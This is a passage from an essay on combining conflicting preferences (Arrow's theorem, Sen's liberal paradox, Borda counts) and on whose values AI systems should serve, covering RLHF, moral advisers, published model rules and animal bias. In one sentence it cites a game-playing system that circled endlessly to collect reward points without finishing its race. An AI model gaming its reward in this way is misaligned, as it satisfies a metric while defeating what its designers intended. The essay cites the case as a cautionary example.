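When all three groups need help, the sprains are irrelevant and the hospital should save the hands. If the dying person dies before treatment begins, the sprains become relevant and the hospital should treat them instead. Yet the hospital was never going to save that person, and nothing has changed for anyone else. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can change in this way, because he thinks the relevance of a claim depends on what else is at stake. A judge who added up every claim would treat the sprains in both cases, but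 would also leave Jones in agony until the match was over.

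## What can be done when people's preferences conflict?

Doctors can often find out how badly each patient will fare without treatment. But villagers deciding how to spend an inheritance may know only that some of them want a well and others want a school. People's preferences are easier to collect than their welfare is to measure, but what people want can differ from what is good for them.

### Wants, interests and votes

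A man who wants to drink from a well, not knowing it is polluted, will not benefit from getting his wish. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, suggests that if preferences determine how well off someone is, they must be the ones that person would have if they were rational, well informed and thinking of their own interests. The last condition matters because people also want things for other people's sake. A childless woman may vote for a school that she will help to pay for and never use. An official who took her vote as a measure of her welfare would wrongly conclude that she gains from the school.

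Hume's spectator responds to people's pleasures and interests, not directly to their wants. If a man wants to drink from a polluted well, a spectator who knows about the pollution foresees his illness and is not pleased for him when he reaches it. Wants still matter indirectly, because people enjoy getting what they want and dislike being refused it.

The spectator can also see how well off people already are, which their preferences may not reveal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Peter is very rich and Paul is desperately poor. Paul wants some of Peter's money transferred to him, and Peter does not. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences would be the same. Someone who looked only at those preferences would have to treat the two transfers alike, although the first feeds a hungry man and the second helps a rich man buy another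 sports car.

### A vote that nobody wins

Suppose three villagers, Ruth, Saul and Tess, have to choose between a well (*x*), a school (*y*) and a bridge (*z*).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Well | School | Bridge |
| Saul | School | Bridge | Well |
| Tess | Bridge | Well | School |

Ruth and Tess prefer the well to the school, Ruth and Saul prefer the school to the bridge, and Saul and Tess prefer the bridge to the well. Whatever the village builds, a two-to-one majority would rather have something else. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

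Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the villagers first choose between the well and the school, the well wins and then loses to the bridge. If they start with the school and the bridge, the school wins and then loses to the well. A chairman who wanted the school would start with the bridge and the well.

### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking that would meet five conditions:

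1. It works whatever rankings people have, provided that each person's ranking is coherent.
2. It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's preferences whatever the others want.

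Arrow showed that if there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets every condition except the second.

The village could give up the first condition if it knew that only certain rankings would occur. Suppose it has settled on a bridge and is deciding how much to spend. Each villager has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other amount. Discussion may help people see a choice in terms of a single question like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, experiments that compared people's preferences before and after discussion fit this idea, but researchers need more evidence. However, a well, a school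 and a bridge don't seem to lie on any single scale.

Giving up the second condition means accepting less than a full ranking. The village could rank one option above another only when everyone does, but then it could not rank the well, the school and the bridge, because the villagers disagree about every pair. It could instead relax the condition only for ties. If the group strictly prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, it must still strictly prefer the first to the third, but ties need not carry over. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a method under this weaker condition always compares every pair and meets Arrow's other conditions, some person, or each member of some group, must have a veto.

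Few people would give up the third or fifth condition. Without the third, the village could follow a ranking that its founder wrote down, regardless of what anyone wants now. Without the fifth, it could always do as Tess wishes.

The fourth condition is easier to question. Borda counting, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended, breaks it by giving points for each place in a person's ranking. Suppose there is a fourth option, a clock, and points run from four for first place down to one for last. Ruth ranks the well first, then the school, the bridge and the clock. Saul and Tess now both rank the school first, then the well, the bridge and the clock. The school wins by 11 points to 10. If Ruth moves the school to the bottom of her list, it gets only 9 points and the well wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the well is better than the school. Ruth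 could therefore get her way by lying. Borda is said to have answered that his method was for honest people. But even when everyone is honest, the method may not pick a winner. In the original cycle, each option comes first, second and third once, so all three tie.

Arrow defended the fourth condition partly by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. But the clock was available, and Ruth's views about it could be observed. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks it was a mistake to impose the condition on ethical judgements, and blames the influence of logical positivism, whose followers distrusted claims that nobody could check by observation.

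### Comparing what people gain

The villagers can also avoid the theorem's result by giving more information than rankings. They might grade each option as good, acceptable or terrible, and choose the one with the highest median grade. This works only if they mean much the same thing by each grade. If Saul grades every option that is less than perfect as terrible, the others learn little more from his grades than they did from his ranking.

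We could also compare how much each person would gain. Arrow thought that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that we must be able to compare the strength of preferences between people, not just measure it for each person separately. Suppose we can, and that the villagers would gain the following amounts.

| | Well | School | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
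| Ruth | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Saul | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Tess | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each villager ranks the options as before, but there is no longer a cycle. A judge who wants the greatest total gain will choose the well, and one who wants the smallest gain to be as large as possible will choose the bridge. The villagers have avoided Arrow's theorem, but they now face the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls about how to combine people's gains.

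Hume's spectator compares people's gains and losses all the time, by sympathising with one person and then another. Arrow's doubt about such comparisons is harder to sustain in ordinary life, where hardly anyone would hesitate to say that a broken leg is worse for Ruth than a missed dinner is for Saul. It is less clear whether anyone could make finer comparisons, such as telling a 5 from a 6 on a numerical scale.

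### Malice, resignation and mistakes

Harsanyi argued that an impartial judge should add up people's utilities, but in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) he excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt someone else.

Under Harsanyi's rule, the town's annoyance could not outweigh what the apprentice from the despised family gains from the joiner's fairness. But someone has to decide which feelings are malicious. A tenant may resent a landlord who has cheated him, and that resentment seems to deserve to count. To distinguish it from the town's resentment of the boy, we have to know who has wronged whom, so we need to make a moral judgement before we add up preferences.

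People who have very little may also learn to want very little. The social theorist Jon Elster discusses such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. If these women had voted on whether to pay for a clinic, many might have said they did not need one.

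More information may not change such a preference, because a widow may already know that she is tired and hungry but expect nothing better. Hume's spectator is better placed to notice her need. In *Of compassion*, in Book 2 of the *Treatise*, Hume observes that we often pity people more when they bear a misfortune calmly, because general rules lead us to imagine the distress that such misfortunes usually cause. A spectator can therefore feel for the widow even if she does not complain. But the spectator may also mistakenly pity a nun who has chosen to live on little and is happy with her choice.

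False beliefs are easier to correct, at least in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a duel that two men both want to fight because each overestimates his chances. Suppose winning is worth 10 to either man and losing is worth −20. If each thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. But the duel is worth fighting only if a man's chance of winning is above two in three, and they cannot both have that. At least one is mistaken, so even a unanimous preference can be a poor guide to what is good for people.

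### Prude and Lewd

Many preferences concern how other people live. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argues that some matters, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, should be up to the individual, even if most of the community is "nosey enough" to have a view. He shows that this modest idea can conflict with Arrow's third condition, known to economists as the Pareto principle, that the group should prefer whatever everyone prefers.

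Sen's example has two characters, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but his wish to corrupt Prude is stronger than his wish to read it, as Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
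|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If what Prude reads is up to Prude, it is better that nobody reads the book than that Prude does. If what Lewd reads is up to Lewd, it is better that Lewd reads it than that nobody does. But both men prefer Prude's reading it to Lewd's reading it, so by the Pareto principle it is better that Prude reads it than that Lewd does. These three judgements form a cycle, so each outcome is worse than one of the others.

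Two critics, Hillinger and Lapham, replied that liberals need not defend a choice that affects other people's welfare. In a response also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1971) called this kind of liberalism an "empty box". Such liberals would defend someone's freedom to read a book or wear a dress only if nobody objected, which is when that freedom least needs defending.

Another way to avoid the cycle is to ignore what each man wants the other to read. That leaves only Prude's wish not to read the book himself and Lewd's wish to read it. Both men then prefer Lewd reading it to Prude reading it, so the cycle disappears. But a general rule against counting preferences about other people's lives would also exclude a mother's wish that her grown-up son would stop drinking, and a citizen's wish that nobody should starve.

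*Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code* instead proposes applying the Pareto principle twice, first to the choice of a code of rights and then to the choices people make within that code, an approach it traces to John Stuart Mill. A right to decide what you read leaves you free to choose how to use it, so Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Hume could defend such a code in much the way he defends property. A spectator might share Prude's disgust at what Lewd is reading and still approve of a convention of leaving readers alone, because the whole scheme benefits nearly everyone. However, Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even if we allow for people's different ways of understanding the same events.

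### Combining, correcting and agreeing

A judge who combines preferences can reach a decision even when people remain bitterly opposed. But the judge has to choose a rule, and the losers may ask why that rule should bind them. Saul gains 1 from the well and would have gained 6 from the school, so the well's higher total will not console him much.

The judge could instead correct people's preferences before combining them, by giving people information and time to reflect. This would probably stop the duel. It might do little to settle the conflict between Ruth, Saul and Tess, who could all know exactly what each project would achieve and still disagree. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what a well-informed person would want. An official who overrules the widows for their own good may be right about the clinic but wrong about their religion.

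Adler considers what would follow if preferences were corrected as far as possible. He discusses versions of the ideal observer theory on which moral facts depend on the preferences of a whole community of ideal advisers. If the advisers always agreed, nobody would need to combine their preferences. But suppose they might rank the options in any way, and we keep conditions much like Arrow's and treat every adviser alike. Then only one rule meets these conditions. It ranks one option above another only when no adviser disagrees, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. Adler avoids Arrow's impossibility by allowing such gaps, but there could be a great many of them. If Ruth, Saul and Tess were the advisers, there would be no fact about which project was best.

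People can also look for principles that they accept for different reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls calls this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. A Catholic may support religious toleration because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and a sceptic may support it because he thinks nobody knows enough about God to justify persecuting anyone. Rawls wants each to support toleration on moral grounds, not just as a truce until one side is strong enough to win.

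People can accept a broad principle and still disagree about what it requires. Prude and Lewd might both believe in toleration but disagree about whether the village library should stock the novel. Some people will also reject any principle that the rest accept. And an agreement among those who take part may neglect those who can't, such as animals and future people.

Ruth, Saul and Tess might agree on a procedure more easily than on a project. They could draw lots. Ruth might accept this because it treats everyone equally, and Saul might accept it because no chairman can rig it. But they would have a one in three chance of getting the school, the project that does the least good in total.

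### Bias before the count

The common point of view can help before anyone counts votes. Suppose Saul ranks the bridge above the well only because he owns a field that the bridge would make valuable. If he sets that interest aside, he ranks the school first, the well second and the bridge third. The well still beats the school with the votes of Ruth and Tess, and it now beats the bridge with the votes of Ruth and Saul, so the cycle is gone.

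But the three may disagree without being biased. Ruth may care most about preventing disease, Saul about the future of the village's children, and Tess about the travellers who drown at the ford. Each may have considered everyone the projects would affect, without favouring friends or neighbours, and still rank the projects as before. They can use Hume's standard to decide whose position to set aside, but it contains no rule for weighing a drowned traveller against a sick child, or for deciding what to build when they weigh them differently.

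## Whose values should an AI system serve?

Suppose Ruth, Saul and Tess ask an AI system which project their village should build. It could do as Ruth says because she is typing, combine what all three want, or work out which project would do the most good. Its designers would have had to choose among these approaches, probably without meeting the villagers.

Researchers call the task of making AI systems act on human values "alignment". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides it into a technical question, how to make a system reliably act on given values, and a normative question, what those values should be. On the normative question, he thinks we should look for principles that people who disagree about morality could all regard as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Much of the present debate starts from this answer.

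He doubts that developers can solve the technical part first and choose the values later. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. This resembles utilitarianism, so it may be easier to build a system that maximises total happiness than one that respects rights. The happiness-maximising system would leave Scanlon's Jones in agony under the equipment until the football match was over.

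### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

Gabriel distinguishes six things a system could follow. The table applies them to an example that is not his, in which Ruth tells an AI assistant to get her a well dug as cheaply as possible.

| What the assistant follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Hires the cheapest digger, who leaves a dry hole |
| Her expressed intentions | Hires the cheapest digger who will find water |
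| Her revealed preferences | Hires her cousin, because she always has before |
| Her informed preferences | Chooses a site above the tannery, which she doesn't know has polluted the water below it |
| Her interests | Pays for a cover that is good for her health, though she would rather save the money |
| Values | Also rejects any site that would dry up Saul's spring |

An AI system that obeys instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Researchers once trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly to collect points without finishing the race. A system that understood people's intentions would avoid such mistakes, but people sometimes intend harm. Preferences inferred from behaviour have the same faults as preferences expressed in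 voting. They can be mistaken, concern other people's private business, or reflect low expectations, as those of the widows near Calcutta did.

Better information would remove some of these faults. But Gabriel cites Hume for the view that a fully informed person can reason well about means while pursuing any end, even a cruel one. Ruth might know exactly what her well would do to Saul's spring and want it anyway. Gabriel uses Hume only for this point and does not mention the common point of view, which Hume would use to explain why other people disapprove of Ruth.

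People disagree less about what is good for someone than about morality in general, which is one argument for having an AI system serve interests. But stealing may be in Ruth's interest, and a system that served everybody's interests would need a way to trade them off and a rule for whether to count animals and people not yet born. Gabriel therefore prefers values, meaning moral principles that leave room for a user's instructions but limit what the user can order. A system can only follow somebody's beliefs about values, so he also has to say whose beliefs it should follow.

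### Principles that people could all accept

Gabriel argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they could not convince everyone of it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. He considers three fairer ways to choose principles.

One is to look for an overlapping consensus, which he thinks human rights may provide, since religious believers and utilitarians can both support them. But people agree most widely about what nobody may do to others, which gives a system little guidance on what it should do. He also cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, though the meanings of these words differed a good deal between guidelines. People from Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

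The other two ways are to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and to combine their actual opinions by voting or discussion. All three start from the idea that people are free and equal. They might choose principles that protect animals, but the procedures don't require them to. Gabriel does warn against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices without noticing them.

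Much of the later research still leaves unclear whose values it refers to. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers, published between 2022 and 2025, on making language models (AI systems that produce text) behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators labelled each paper by the behaviour it aimed at, and the most common label was "underspecified". The papers often failed to define the population whose values or preferences they used, and rarely gave a theoretical reason for their choices. Dönmez and Falenska closely read only the papers on values, morals and culture and a selection of the others, so they cannot say exactly how common these faults are.

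### An artificial impartial judge

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, had earlier proposed giving each person their own moral adviser, a piece of software modelled on Firth's ideal observer. Someone who cares about animals might ask it where to eat, and it would check how local restaurants get their meat, which few diners have time to do. It would handle far more facts than a person can, have no emotions to distort its advice, and give the same advice whenever the circumstances and principles were the same.

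Firth's observer gives one verdict for everyone, but this adviser judges by the user's own principles. If users cannot state their principles, it asks what they think about particular cases and works out rules from their answers. A Catholic could choose a version that a Catholic expert had set up. The adviser might tell a utilitarian to give away half her income, and she might then settle on a third or decide that she was not a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu count such surprises as an advantage because they make people examine their principles.

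The adviser is therefore only as impartial as its user wants it to be. If the customs officer told it that he valued his family and friends above everyone else, it would help him favour them more efficiently. Giubilini and Savulescu recognise this danger and suggest basic "moral filters", which a pool of experts would choose. These would stop the software from recommending theft or killing, even in the rare cases where either might be right. A filter against theft should protect the travellers the officer overcharges, but it might not protect the villagers who eat the spoiled grain, because he steals nothing from them. The experts would have to think of the villagers and decide that their interests count, and the proposal includes no procedure for choosing the experts.

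In their one reference to Hume, Giubilini and Savulescu say that in a "Humean perspective", to believe that something is right is to approve of it, and that the adviser cannot replace this approval because it is an emotion. Hume could accept an adviser that helps establish the facts and leaves approval to the user, since he thinks reason must often establish the facts before we feel approval or disapproval. The adviser could tell the sister how miserable her brother's clerks are, but she would have to feel the disapproval herself.

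Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) later suggested, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, using AI to reduce ignorance, confusion and bias in human moral judgement, with kidney allocation as their test case. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser built from several language models. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, critics object that detached advisers assume stable principles that apply everywhere, although people's values change with experience and culture. These critics would prefer a system that questions users and leaves the decision to them. Their objection is stronger against the experts' filters than against the rest of Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, which already follows the user's values.

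*Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (Tomczak, 2023) starts from Smith and does not mention Hume. We build Smith's impartial spectator from the attitudes of people around us, so it knows no more than we do. Tomczak suggests that an AI system trained on evidence from many societies could supplement it and might detect a prejudice that we share with all our neighbours.

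He also warns that a system that knew only our own society would repeat its prejudices, and that people who took its advice would strengthen them. Suppose it learned from the letters of the town that despised the joiner's apprentice. It would tell the townspeople that their annoyance was reasonable. They would then write more letters like the first ones, and the next version would learn from those. Letters from other towns would help only if people there objected to the prejudice.

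Tomczak sees a further difficulty if the machine and our own conscience disagree. Even if engineers could explain exactly how the machine reached its verdict, we could not tell from the explanation whether the machine or our conscience was better justified. He also thinks true sympathy requires an understanding of emotions, which AI systems lacked when he wrote.

### Combining people's judgements

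Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory, the field to which Arrow's theorem belongs, should guide this process. Developers have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their feedback. The paper suggests, among other things, applying a voting rule to people's rankings before training the second model on the result.

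Developers who don't choose a rule for combining people's preferences may still be using one. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that when people disagree for reasons the data don't record, standard preference learning implicitly ranks answers by Borda count.

Extra options can change the result of a Borda count. Suppose three villagers prefer the well to the school and two prefer the school to the well. With two points for first place and one for second, the well wins by 8 to 7. Someone then adds a second school plan, identical except for a worse roof, and everybody ranks it just below the first. Points now run from three down to one, and the original school plan beats the well by 12 to 11, though nobody has changed their mind about either. Language models can easily produce many nearly identical answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Ariel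 Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang show that the standard method is vulnerable to such copies, and propose a version that takes into account how similar the answers are. Arrow's theorem implies, though, that no rule for combining rankings avoids every fault.

### Choosing a rule without knowing your place

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested another of Gabriel's suggestions in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, in which some members had much richer fields than others. Participants chose a rule for an AI assistant, which would either help the people in the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, mainly by working in the rich ones. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others were behind a veil of ignorance and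 did not.

The table shows how many times higher the odds of choosing to help the worst off were behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the first | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Participants moved a figure around a virtual field | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the rest of the group were computer programs | 4.5 times as high |
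| 5 | 235 | The rules had only the names "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No reliable difference |

The size of the effect is uncertain because the first result is compatible with any value from 2.7 to 37.6. The fifth study suggests that the veil works partly by making people think about the descriptions of the rules.

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field and asked which rule they would choose now. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst off behind the veil kept that rule even though it would now cost them money, compared with 30 per cent of those who had chosen it knowing their field. For the rule of collecting the most trees, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the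 veil, and their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent.

These results seem to favour Rawls over Harsanyi, since someone with an equal chance of getting each field would expect more trees from the rule that maximised the total. But participants could choose only between two rules. They could not choose to maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students mostly preferred. Most participants also lived in the United Kingdom, and the stakes were a small bonus. The veil hid only which of the group's four places a participant had. Weidinger and colleagues had already decided that the AI assistant should serve those four people, so the experiment could not show whether people behind a veil would count anyone else.

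### Agreements and institutions

An assistant would be useless if it had to organise a vote or an experiment before every decision. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine and colleagues start from the contractualist idea that a system should act on agreements that the people affected would accept under the right conditions. Because reaching such agreements takes a lot of time and resources, they propose that AI systems use shortcuts to estimate what people would agree to, and put in more effort where a shortcut is likely to go wrong.

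Suppose an assistant manages bookings for a village hall. Usually it can give the hall to whoever asked first. If a grieving family needs the hall on the night of a dance, the assistant might work out what both sides would accept. If the council wants to sell the hall, the assistant should probably ask everyone. This approach is practical, but the assistant could easily apply the first-come rule without realising that someone had a serious objection. It also has to decide who the parties are before it can estimate what they would agree to.

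In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can do exactly what its operator intends and still harm society, because the operator's goals may be bad for other people. For example, a user of a social network wants meaningful connection with others, but the recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The revenue figures do not distinguish meaningful connection from compulsive scrolling. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align institutions together with AI systems.

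Edelman and colleagues also object to two common ways of representing values. A list of preferences records what people choose but not why, so someone who puts work before family out of ambition looks the same as someone who does so under social pressure. Written principles can include reasons, but a system may apply them badly in new situations. A system with a rule against slurs, for instance, might ban members of a minority who have reclaimed one. They propose "thick" models of value, which would represent how values support one another and distinguish values from cravings and passing fashions.

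Such a model might represent the rejection of slavery as moral progress, whereas a list of preferences would represent it only as a change of taste. But somebody has to decide what counts as a value and what counts as a craving. Edelman and colleagues say their approach leaves people free to choose their own values, yet it also limits what can count as one. An admirer of Pascal might well ask whether Pascal's fasting would count as a value or a craving. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

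### The rules that developers publish

In practice, companies decide how their models weigh these claims, and some publish their rules. As examples of written principles, Edelman and colleagues cite the *Model Spec* of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the "constitutional" method of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The 2025 editions of the *Model Spec* rank instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from a business that builds a product on the model, and then the user's. One stated goal is to prevent serious harm to "users or others", but that phrase leaves unclear whether "others" includes animals.

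Anthropic's January 2026 constitution distinguishes those whose instructions Claude follows (Anthropic, businesses and users) from everybody else. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate to the other party but need not represent that party's interests. The constitution favours conduct that people with many different outlooks could reasonably accept, and mentions the veil of ignorance as an aid to moral thinking.

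Both documents thus separate whose instructions a model follows from whose interests it considers. If the customs officer asked a model to help him sell his spoiled grain, his instructions would not settle whether it should help, because the villagers' illness would count as a harm to others. Those others include people who have no dealings with him or the model, a much wider group than Hume's narrow circle.

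Anthropic's constitution also lists the welfare of any non-human beings whose interests matter morally among the things Claude should consider, alongside others such as privacy, fairness and creative expression, but does not rank them. Claude would therefore have a reason to consider the hens when designing a cheap cage for them, but could not work out from the list how much weight to give their suffering against cheaper eggs.

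### How models treat animals

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports an argument by Tse and colleagues (2025) that current alignment methods leave animals out entirely. They suspect that language models will spread harmful attitudes and false information about animals as a result, especially as people come to rely on the models for company and education. Anthropic's constitution does take animals into account, but testing is needed to find out how models actually respond.

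In *What Do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues compiled 1,850 questions from Reddit and 2,500 artificial ones covering 50 kinds of animal and 50 situations. They used language models both to answer the questions and to judge whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. The results differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal. However, the models used as judges may have shared some of the attitudes they were supposed to detect.

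In *Speciesism in AI*, Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025) tested whether models discriminate by species. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but seldom condemned them. When asked directly, they expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than human participants did, but they chose more often than the participants to save one human over several animals. When a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference, and they tended to favour an animal described as more capable than the human. They may therefore have been responding to mental ability more than to species, which would disadvantage Sesha.

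The models also often defended harm to farm animals but refused to defend similar harm to other animals. Mental ability explains this less well, since pigs are about as capable as many pets. More likely, the models learned the distinction from people who eat pigs and keep dogs. Tomczak worries about this kind of inherited prejudice. These tests examined what models write, not whether readers adopt the same attitudes, and newer models may answer differently.

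Researchers who run such tests also need a moral standard of their own. Defending a practice for pigs while condemning it for dogs looks inconsistent on almost any view. But saving one person rather than several pigs is a mistake only if the pigs' moral status is high enough, so researchers whose benchmark counts it as a mistake have taken a position on the moral status of pigs.
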